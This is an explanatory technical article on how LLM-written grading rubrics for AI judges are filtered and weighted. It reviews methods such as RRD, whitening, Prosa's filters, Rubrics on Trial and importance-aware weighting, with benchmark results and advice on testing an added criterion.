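With a correlation of only 0.2, the upper bound on the error rate never drops below 67%, however many criteria there are. Guessing is wrong 50% of the time, so the bound is almost no help in estimating the real error rate. It's loose even when errors are unrelated, since 20 criteria with unrelated errors would fail to pick the better answer only about 5% of the time. The bound is more useful for showing that a rubric needs criteria that tend to favor the better answer and don't share their errors.

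The first assumption, that the criteria do better than chance, is the point in dispute. Many generated criteria may not, and the direction check may not remove all of them. Even a criterion with a positive μ can raise the limit if it is weak and overlaps with the others. The same trade-off applies to summed scores.

#### Whitening

The ideal weights depend on each criterion's μ, which is unknown without labels, but a developer can use unlabelled answers to estimate how the criteria correlate. Whitening uses these correlations to convert the scores into uncorrelated scores with equal variance, then weights them equally. This is equivalent to weighting the original criteria in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is their covariance matrix and 1 is a vector of ones.

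Suppose clarity and readability are correlated at 0.8, accuracy is unrelated to both, and all three have the same variance. Whitening lowers the weights of clarity and readability from a third each to 30% each, and raises the weight of accuracy from a third to 40%. If clarity and readability were almost identical, together they would still get about 59% of the weight. Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it, so the overlap check is still needed.

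### Does it work on JudgeBench?

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, labelled using answer keys and automatic tests. JudgeBench therefore measures whether a judge can find the correct answer, which may not be the one people would prefer.

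Shen and colleagues also used Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote rubrics and used them to judge the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
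| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The PPE results are the most relevant to agreement with people. Both judges did worse with rubrics written in one pass than with no rubric, even when the model had seen sample answers. The full method improved them by 4.0 to 6.6 points.

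#### How do ties count?

Ties probably explain why GPT-4o scored only 42.9%, below the 50% usually expected from guessing. In the original JudgeBench procedure, the judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Tan and colleagues count a pair as wrong if the judge contradicts itself or calls a tie both times, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%.

With a yes/no rubric, two answers often get the same total. Shen and colleagues say the judge prefers the answer with the higher total, but they give no rule for ties. If 30% of pairs were tied and the rubric were right on 60% of the rest, its accuracy would be 42% with ties counted as errors and 57% with ties given half credit.

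Other results fit this explanation. *Rubrics on Trial* gives half credit for ties, and its rubrics written from the question alone scored 67.3% on JudgeBench, although with different models. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states no rule for ties, and its similar rubrics scored only 32% to 37% with three Qwen2.5 models.

If ties did count as errors, the table exaggerates the benefit of RRD. In the example above, extra criteria that broke every tie at random would raise accuracy from 42% to 57% without adding any information. RRD splits the criteria that many answers satisfy, so it should produce fewer ties even when the new criteria are no good. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging code, avoids part of this problem by comparing how well the two answers meet a criterion.

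#### Did the filters or the sample answers help?

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the full method scored 30.4 points higher than rubrics written from the question alone. Using sample answers to write the rubrics added 23.9 of those points, splitting and filtering added 3.2, and whitening added 3.3. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points and the two smaller gains are uncertain. On PPE, which is much larger, the three steps added 9.5, 6.5 and 2.5 points.

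Shen and colleagues didn't test RRD without the direction check or without the overlap check. The gain from "filtering" therefore includes the gain from splitting criteria, and splitting may account for most of it.

RRD's score depended heavily on which models wrote the sample answers. With equal weights, it scored 70.0% on JudgeBench when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini, but 57.4% when they all came from GPT-4o. With samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model, it scored 54.3%, slightly below the score with no rubric.

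Gemini may simply have solved problems that GPT-4o got wrong. One JudgeBench question asks whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible evidence in a lawsuit. The prompt forbids criteria that answer the question directly, but a final criterion nearly stated the correct option by requiring the answer to identify the exception for cases where character is an essential element of a claim.

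#### What did later tests find?

Sun and colleagues ran RRD on RubricBench, where it scored 57.6%, about what their judges averaged with ordinary self-generated rubrics or with no rubrics. Building RRD's rubrics took 273,232 judgments of sample answers, about 238 per question.

In *Rubrics on Trial*, RRD with equal weights averaged 71.6% over nine test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in one pass. The differences on some individual sets were much larger, with RRD scoring 10.7 points higher on JudgeBench's reasoning questions and 9.7 points lower on a set of safety questions.

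Some of Shen and colleagues' published examples also contain criteria that the checks should have removed. In one, the user says that there are 10 apples today and 1 was eaten yesterday, then asks how many are left. The first draft rubric required the answer 10. RRD then added a criterion for "a creative interpretation of the scenario" and another for storytelling that enhances engagement. These two criteria are nearly duplicates, and a plain, correct answer fails both.

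Another user wanted a sales email that was as short as possible. The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a 100-word limit. The final rubric had 30, which an email could hardly meet while staying short. Some required a metaphor, industry case studies, statistics and an outline of the service. Two covered search engine rankings, but only one vague criterion covered concise language.

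### Prosa's five filters

RRD tests criteria on a few sample answers to each question. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on the answers of all the models they wanted to rank. Their benchmark, *Prosa*, contains 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 saw three models' answers and then wrote 12,920 yes/no criteria using RRD's first prompt. Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) applied these criteria to the answers of 16 models.

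The filters remove:

- trivial criteria, which all 16 models pass
- impossible criteria, which all 16 models fail
- misaligned criteria, which the two top-scoring models fail and the bottom-scoring model passes
- unstable criteria, on which one judge changes its verdict across three identical runs
- questions that have no criteria left

The first three filters require at least two of the three judges to agree. Together, the filters removed 4,512 criteria (34.9%) and 19 questions.

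| Scoring method | Models with the same rank | Unanimous verdicts | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 7 of 16 | – | 2.24 |
| All criteria | 14 of 16 | 87.6% | 2.22 |
| Filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 83.8% | 3.26 |

The second column compares the two judges that agreed least. Most of the improvement in ranking came from using yes/no criteria, and the filters settled only the last two positions. Agreement on individual verdicts fell because judges agree most easily on criteria that every model passes.

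Malaquias Junior and colleagues report the 47% increase in the average gap between models as a sign that the benchmark separates them better, but most of the increase may come from dividing by a smaller maximum score. Deleting a criterion that all models pass, or all fail, lowers the maximum without changing the differences in points. If all 4,512 deleted criteria had been of these two kinds, the gaps would have grown by about 54% without any new information.

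A larger weakness is that the judges' verdicts decide which criteria stay, and the team then treats agreement among those same verdicts as evidence that the filters work. The team hasn't yet compared the rankings with human judgments, so even perfect agreement among the three judges could mean they share a mistake. GPT-5.2 also wrote the criteria and one of the sample answers, and it came first in the ranking.

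*FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark that grades financial research reports, discarded most of its generated criteria. It began with an average of 139 per question. A filter for consistent verdicts left about 35, and a second filter for criteria that distinguish between the products left 25, mostly by removing criteria that nearly every report met.

### Rubrics on Trial

A criterion can be stable and separate many answers without making an answer better. *Rubrics on Trial* tests for this directly by writing answers that differ on one criterion. It starts with an empty rubric, and an LLM proposes one addition at a time or splits an existing criterion. Each new criterion faces two comparisons:

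1. An LLM writes an answer that meets the new criterion and everything already in the rubric. It then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails only the new criterion.
2. An LLM writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion but meets the rest of the rubric. It then edits that answer as little as possible so that it passes.

Another call compares the answers in each pair without being given the criteria. The new criterion stays only if the version that meets it wins both comparisons.

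The second comparison filters out criteria that look useful only because an answer gets worse when it is edited to fail them. For example, one question asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. In the first comparison, the original answer factorises the other numbers, while the edited one just states the answer. The original wins because it gives a reason. In the second comparison, the starting answer explains in one step that 29 is the only number not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

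This process raised average accuracy across nine test sets from 71.1% with one-pass rubrics to 79.2%. Accuracy fell to 76.1% without the second comparison and 77.3% without the first. The gain depended on which model applied the finished rubrics. On JudgeBench, it was 11.5 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge but only 3.1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had scored much higher than GPT-4.1-mini with the one-pass rubrics.

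Testing criteria is a more reliable way to find harmful ones than reading them. In a separate experiment, an LLM added one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 HealthBench rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite identified the original rubric as better 15% of the time when it read the two rubrics, and 76% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each one. Human reviewers may do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

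The same test could start from a human rubric instead of an empty one, to check criteria that an LLM judge adds, such as engagement or clarity. None of these experiments did this. The final decision also depends on an LLM's overall preference, so the method can't correct that preference when it's wrong. If the comparing model favors a cheerful tone, a criterion that rewards one may win both comparisons.

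### Should similar criteria be merged?

Fu and colleagues object to removing criteria just because they are similar. They have one model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), then pool the lists and delete a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

They give two reasons not to merge overlapping criteria. First, an LLM would have to judge whether two criteria overlap, and that judgment may be biased. Second, when several roles independently produce similar criteria, the repetition may be a sign of importance, and merging would remove it.

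Their example of a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange shows that overlap between criteria can help or hurt. Two of the criteria reward an answer for admitting that the task is impractical. Keeping both gives extra weight to the most important point, which a rubric written without roles missed completely. But two other similar criteria are against overgeneralising, and keeping both of those gives extra weight to a much more generic requirement.

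Fu and colleagues tested merging by having an LLM combine overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench.

| Model | Exact duplicates removed | Similar criteria merged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.1% | 57.1% |

The GPT-OSS models in the same test lost more than 12 points. This is strong evidence against that way of merging, but the reason for the drop is less clear. A shorter list produces more ties, which may count as errors. The LLM may also have deleted criteria that weren't duplicates. The team could have tested whether repetition signals importance by merging similar criteria and giving each merged criterion the combined weight of the originals. If accuracy recovered, the lost emphasis would have caused the drop.

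The five roles are also less independent than five people, because the same model plays all of them and may show the same tendencies in each. But the roles do add some variety. With the 3B model, pooling five runs of an ordinary prompt gave 45.1% on JudgeBench, 10 points less than using five roles.

Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a preference usually depends on a few important factors, so a long list with overlapping criteria can mislead a model trained on it. The two views are compatible if the important factors are the ones that come up repeatedly. In that case, a short list with explicit weights would be better than a long one in which each criterion's weight depends on how often the model repeated it.

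### What do the filters throw away?

A filter that treats a stronger model's answers as better will tend to remove criteria on which that model does badly. Shen and colleagues warn that the direction check can fail on topics where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal, since a more capable model isn't necessarily better in these respects. For such topics, they recommend turning the check off, using several strong models, or exempting the affected criteria. The poor result on safety questions in the rerun of RRD fits their warning, although the rerun didn't isolate the effect of the direction check.

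Prosa's filter for misaligned criteria uses the models' current ranking, which creates a similar problem. If the top models share a bad habit, such as writing answers that are too long, the filter may remove a criterion that penalizes it because those models fail it. Their lead then grows, and the ranking looks more reliable.

The filter can also delete a valid criterion by accident, because it looks at only three models' answers to one question. Suppose each of the top two models meets a valid criterion 60% of the time and the bottom model meets it 40% of the time. If their results are independent, the filter deletes the criterion in about 6% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the percentages are reversed, so that the criterion is misaligned, the filter deletes it in only 22% of cases.

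Criteria that every model passes or every model fails are safe to ignore when ranking those models, but not when judging new ones. A new model might leave out a warning against a dangerous drug dose that all earlier models included. A criterion that all current models fail may describe something later models should learn to do, such as noticing that a request can't be fulfilled. Prosa freezes its filtered list to give later models the same test, so the removed criteria are not restored.

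A developer can avoid much of this by filtering only the criteria a model has added and leaving the human rubric intact. Someone should also read the deleted criteria, especially those about safety, length and uncertainty. The developer can keep trivial and impossible criteria on a separate list that doesn't affect the ranking, and use it to spot when a new model fails something every earlier model passed or passes something they all failed.

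## Weighting the criteria that remain

A rubric can still rank the wrong response first after pruning. In the earlier example about the capital of France, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats the correct answer because it meets two of the three criteria. A developer who wants to keep all three has to decide how much each should count. There are four main ways to do this.

| Weights | What they require | How they fail |
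|---|---|---|
| Equal | Only the direction of each criterion | Minor and overlapping criteria count too much |
| Chosen directly by an LLM | The question and the rubric | The numbers are unreliable |
| Derived from comparisons between criteria | The question, the rubric and many LLM calls | The LLM may misjudge importance, and harmful criteria keep some weight |
| Learned from human labels | Dozens to thousands of labelled texts | The weights fit noise when labels are few, and copy the raters' biases |

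### Why do equal weights often do well?

The classic defence of equal weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Dawes (1979). In one example, Dawes predicted how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using the students' test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. Predictions with equal weights correlated 0.48 with the ratings. Predictions with regression weights estimated on half the students correlated only 0.38 with the ratings on new cases.

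The table shows this example and two others. The human judges were clinical psychologists for the psychiatric patients, fellow students for the grades, and the admissions committee for the faculty ratings.

| Prediction | Cases per predictor | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 78 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
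| Faculty ratings | 37 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where it had by far the most data. Dawes estimated that regression may need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights outperform equal weights on new cases. By that rule, a rubric with 6 criteria would need about 90 to 120 labelled texts, and one with 20 criteria would need 300 to 400.

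Equal weights do well because changing the weights usually changes the total little. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Even random weights beat the human judges on average in all three examples, as long as each predictor's weight had the right sign.

Dawes argued that experts should choose the predictors and a formula should add them up, because people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. An LLM may add criteria that favour the worse answer, and equal weighting would then raise that answer's score. His argument therefore supports equal weights for a carefully chosen rubric, but not for an unfiltered list of criteria.

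Equal weights also double-count overlapping criteria. Dawes describes how Denver chose new police ammunition when policymakers couldn't agree on priorities. They gave equal weight to stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. But experts' ratings of the two risks were almost identical, so safety in effect got two-thirds of the weight. The bullet they chose was better than the old one on all three criteria, so the double counting did no obvious harm there.

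### Can an LLM choose the weights?

The alternative that takes the least compute is to have an LLM assign a numerical weight to every criterion in one reply. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, these weights gave an average accuracy of 73.2% across six benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for equal weights, but did worse than equal weights on two of them. Asking for broad levels of importance instead of numbers raised the average to 74.5%, as did averaging the weights from several replies.

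An LLM can also choose both the dimensions and their weights. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, DnA-Eval, on five tasks with two models. In each case an LLM picked three dimensions and set their weights. The weighted total matched human ratings better than a single overall score in four of the ten cases and worse in six. Many of the differences were small, and the worse results may have come from the dimensions rather than the weights.

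### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

*Not All Criteria Matter* introduced Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW) in October 2026. Instead of asking an LLM for numbers, it asks which of two criteria matters more. It does this separately for each user question:

1. An LLM reads the question and the whole rubric, then compares every pair of criteria in both display orders. It may also answer that neither matters more.
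2. A program fills in a matrix of ratios. If the LLM picks the same criterion both times, that criterion gets a fixed ratio, α, over the other one. In every other case the ratio is 1.
3. The program uses the matrix's principal eigenvector as the weights, scaled so that they add up to 1.
4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the LLM repeats them all with its earlier verdicts and reasons in view. The program keeps the new matrix only if it's more consistent.

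#### An example with three criteria

Suppose the LLM decides that a correct answer matters more than either a heading or a friendly closing, and that neither of those two matters more than the other. If α is 3, the matrix is:

| | Correct answer | Heading | Friendly closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. The principal eigenvector is the one with the largest growth factor. For this matrix, it is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The top row gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, and each of the other rows gives 0.6, so all three numbers triple.

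With these weights, the correct answer without a heading or closing scores 0.6, and the wrong answer with both scores 0.4. With equal weights, the wrong answer would score higher, 0.67 to 0.33.

The result depends on α. At α = 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers tie. If the rubric had five minor criteria, α would have to be above 5 for the correct answer to win. ICW makes each minor criterion count for less, but if a judge keeps adding them, their combined weight can still exceed that of the important criterion.

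The growth factor also shows whether the ratios contradict each other. It equals the number of criteria when the ratios are consistent, as they are here, and is higher otherwise. If the LLM ranked the correct answer above the heading and the heading above the closing, but the closing above the correct answer, the factor would rise from 3 to 4.33 and each weight would be a third. ICW repeats the comparisons because such contradictions would bring back equal weights.

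#### Results on six benchmarks

Every method used the same criteria and pass/fail verdicts, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 compared the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the verdicts. ResearchQA contains scholarly questions, RM-Chat and Chat-Hard contain pairs of chat answers with subtle differences, and Precise-IF tests whether answers follow exact instructions. The table shows preference accuracy in percent and includes whitening, which gives correlated criteria less weight, for comparison.

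| Benchmark | Equal | Direct from an LLM | Whitening | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Precise-IF | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW did best on all six, with an average gain of 2.6 points over equal weights. Whitening gained 1.7 points without judging importance, so reducing double counting may account for much of ICW's benefit. ICW also prompts the LLM to treat duplicates as less important.

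The team selected α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, and names no held-out data for that choice. If it used the test pairs, the reported gains are too large. The choice of α probably matters little, because ICW beat whitening on average across four benchmarks at every tested value of 2 or more. The repeated comparisons matter more, because without them accuracy on Chat-Hard was 80.4%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights.

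The gain also depends on which model gives the verdicts. When GPT-4.1-mini gave them, ICW raised accuracy by 1.3 points on RubricBench but lowered it by 0.3 points on ResearchQA.

Better weights may also help in training. Qwen2.5 3B had a length-adjusted win rate of 16.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions. This rose to 19.1% after training on equally weighted rubric scores and to 23.5% after training with ICW instead. But GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models, which may have favoured ICW.

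#### What can't ICW fix?

ICW gives every criterion a positive weight, so a misaligned criterion still favours the worse answer. The LLM may also lack the knowledge to rank criteria in a specialist field such as medicine. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for three criteria to 380 for twenty, before any repeats. On Precise-IF, GPT-4.1 processed about 186,000 input tokens per question. The same weights apply to every answer to a question, so the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of answers.

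The experiments didn't add a judge's own dimensions to a human rubric. Of the six benchmarks, only RubricBench had human-written criteria. ICW gained 2.4 points there and an average of 2.7 on the others, so there is little sign that it helps more with criteria from other sources.

### Learning weights from human labels

Human labels can show which criteria people's judgments follow. These are easy to work out when people scored with a fixed points scheme. Rao and Callison-Burch had pass/fail marks and total scores for about 300 student answers to each of four chemistry questions, but not the points for each criterion. They recovered the points by regression, which explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores for three of the questions. Overall ratings of quality rarely follow such a clear formula.

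#### HD-Eval

In *HD-Eval*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 split the task into criteria and score the texts on each one. They then fitted a statistical model that weights these scores to predict human scores. They measured how much each criterion contributes by shuffling its scores among the texts and checking how much worse the predictions got. They split only the most useful criteria further, building a hierarchy down to a third layer.

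The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings when half of each dataset served for training.

| Way of combining the criteria | News summaries | Conversations | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hierarchy, GPT-4's own score | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Plain average | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Small neural network | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

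Learning the weights helped most for text written from data, where a plain average of all the criteria did worse than GPT-4's own score. But the decision tree did worse than the plain average on all three datasets, even though it had the same labels as the other models. Linear regression's correlation also fell to 0.50, well below the plain average, when it had a quarter of the conversations instead of half, which fits Dawes's warning.

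#### LLM-Rubric

Raters can agree about a text's qualities and still give different overall scores. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) therefore predicted individual raters' scores. They wrote nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant. One was about overall satisfaction, and the others covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. GPT-3.5 answered each question separately, giving a probability for each possible score.

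A small neural network turned these probabilities into a prediction for one rater. Part of the network was shared by all raters and part was specific to each, so it could adjust for a rater who rarely gives top marks or one who cares about citations. It was trained on 741 completed questionnaires from 24 raters, about 31 each, and tested on 223 new conversations.

GPT-3.5's satisfaction score had a correlation of 0.14 with the raters' scores. Adjusting it for each rater raised this to 0.21, and adding the other eight questions raised it to 0.35. Without the rater-specific part, the network reached only 0.20 with all nine questions. Extra dimensions can therefore help when their weights come from human labels, although people wrote the questions in this case.

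Hashemi and colleagues also removed one question at a time. Removing the question about redundancy made almost no difference, but removing the one about how often claims had citations lowered the correlation to 0.08, which is lower than with the satisfaction question alone. The network therefore seems sensitive to which questions it receives.

Better weights can't make up for inaccurate scores. When the network also received each rater's own answers to the other eight questions, its correlation with that rater's satisfaction score rose to 0.72. GPT-3.5's inaccurate answers were therefore a bigger problem than how the network combined them. Newer judges may score more accurately.

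#### How many labels do newer methods need?

Ryan and colleagues designed AutoMetrics to work with about 80 human labels. An LLM writes candidate criteria, and the method adds suitable measures from a collection of 48 existing ones. It then uses partial least squares, which here weights each standardised criterion in proportion to its correlation with the labels. It keeps the criteria with the largest weights, refits using only those, and drops any LLM-written ones with negative weights.

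This is more stable than ordinary regression because it doesn't separate the effects of overlapping criteria, but it leaves some double counting. In the earlier example, accuracy had a correlation of 0.6 with the label and engagement 0.3, so accuracy would get twice the weight. If the two criteria had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the weighted total's correlation with the label would be 0.60, the same as for accuracy alone. If they had a correlation of 0.9, it would be only 0.51.

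On product descriptions, AutoMetrics raised agreement with people from 0.16 to 0.33 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Agreement here is Kendall's tau, which compares how often two rankings agree on the order of a pair with how often they disagree. On travel plans, where the dataset had only 72 examples, agreement fell from 0.20 to −0.03.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested learned weights on a much larger scale. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They learned separate weights for each of 17 datasets, using labels from people, AI models or benchmarks. The weighted judgments matched held-out labels 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.5% for the judges' own overall verdicts. Excluding one dataset, whose labels were very easy to predict from differences in style, reduces the gain from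 5.5 to 4.0 percentage points.

For four of the judges, Cao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. The table shows the average for those four.

| Labels per dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None (overall verdict) | 67.1% |
| 32 | 67.5% |
| 64 | 68.2% |
| 128 | 69.0% |
| 256 | 70.3% |
| All (about 2,000) | 71.9% |

Two of the four judges did slightly worse with 32 labels than with none. Basing weights on a few dozen labels is therefore risky, but a few hundred can bring a worthwhile gain.

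Most of the 87 attributes added very little. With all the training labels, the six attributes with the largest weights reached 70.9% and the top twelve reached 71.6%. The other 75 added only 0.3 points. A long list may still be useful for finding the twelve that matter, since these differed between judges and datasets. The direction of an attribute could also change. Preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another.

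### How to test one added dimension

A developer can find out whether a dimension such as engagement helps on a particular task by comparing totals with and without it:

1. Before looking at any results, define engagement and choose the judge, the weighting method and the measure of agreement.
2. Collect texts with overall human labels and set some of them aside. Keep all the answers to one question in the same group.
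3. Score the original dimensions once. Score engagement in a separate call, so that adding it can't change the other scores.
4. Calculate the totals with and without engagement. For learned weights, fit both versions on the labels that aren't set aside.
5. Measure how well each total agrees with the labels that are set aside, and subtract one result from the other.
6. Draw a new sample of the same size from the set-aside questions, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference again. Do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the change. This method is called the bootstrap.

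It matters that the totals with and without engagement are both fitted to human labels, because fitting can improve a judge's scores even when no dimension is added. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that even a simple logistic regression fitted to a few human labels did better than raw LLM ratings. If only the total with engagement were fitted, that gain would look like an effect of engagement.

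Suppose there are 400 held-out pairs of answers, each from a different question. The preferred answer has the higher original total in 280 of them. Adding engagement corrects 30 wrong verdicts and makes 22 correct ones wrong, which raises the count to 288. That is a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 5.5, so adding engagement might help or slightly hurt. At the same rates, narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 1,250 pairs.

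#### Why measure the uncertainty of the difference?

Comparing separate intervals for the two totals can miss a real change. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.275, with an interval from 0.145 to 0.405. Two intervals that wide would overlap even if a new dimension had raised the correlation by 0.1. An interval for the difference is usually much narrower because both totals come from the same texts and share many errors.

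In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two AI research systems average scores of 0.62 and 0.69, with overlapping confidence intervals. But in a question-by-question comparison of the systems, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The gap wasn't statistically significant with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, so it's worth repeating a test with a second judge.

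Several verdicts about one answer aren't independent. In another experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, showing the judge five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 pass/fail decisions about student answers. Many of those decisions shared an answer, so Rao and Callison-Burch didn't treat the gain as statistically significant. For the same reason, the bootstrap should resample whole questions with all their answers.

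#### What else could explain a gain?

Adding any score can help by averaging out noise in the others, so the developer should also try replacing engagement with a repeat run of an existing dimension, such as accuracy. If the repeat run helps as much, the gain doesn't come from measuring engagement. With pass/fail criteria, ties should earn half credit so that random tie-breaking doesn't count as a gain.

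Testing many dimensions makes a lucky result more likely. If ten useless dimensions each have a 2.5% chance of showing a clear gain, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 22%. A developer who picks the best of ten should test it again on labels that weren't used to choose it.
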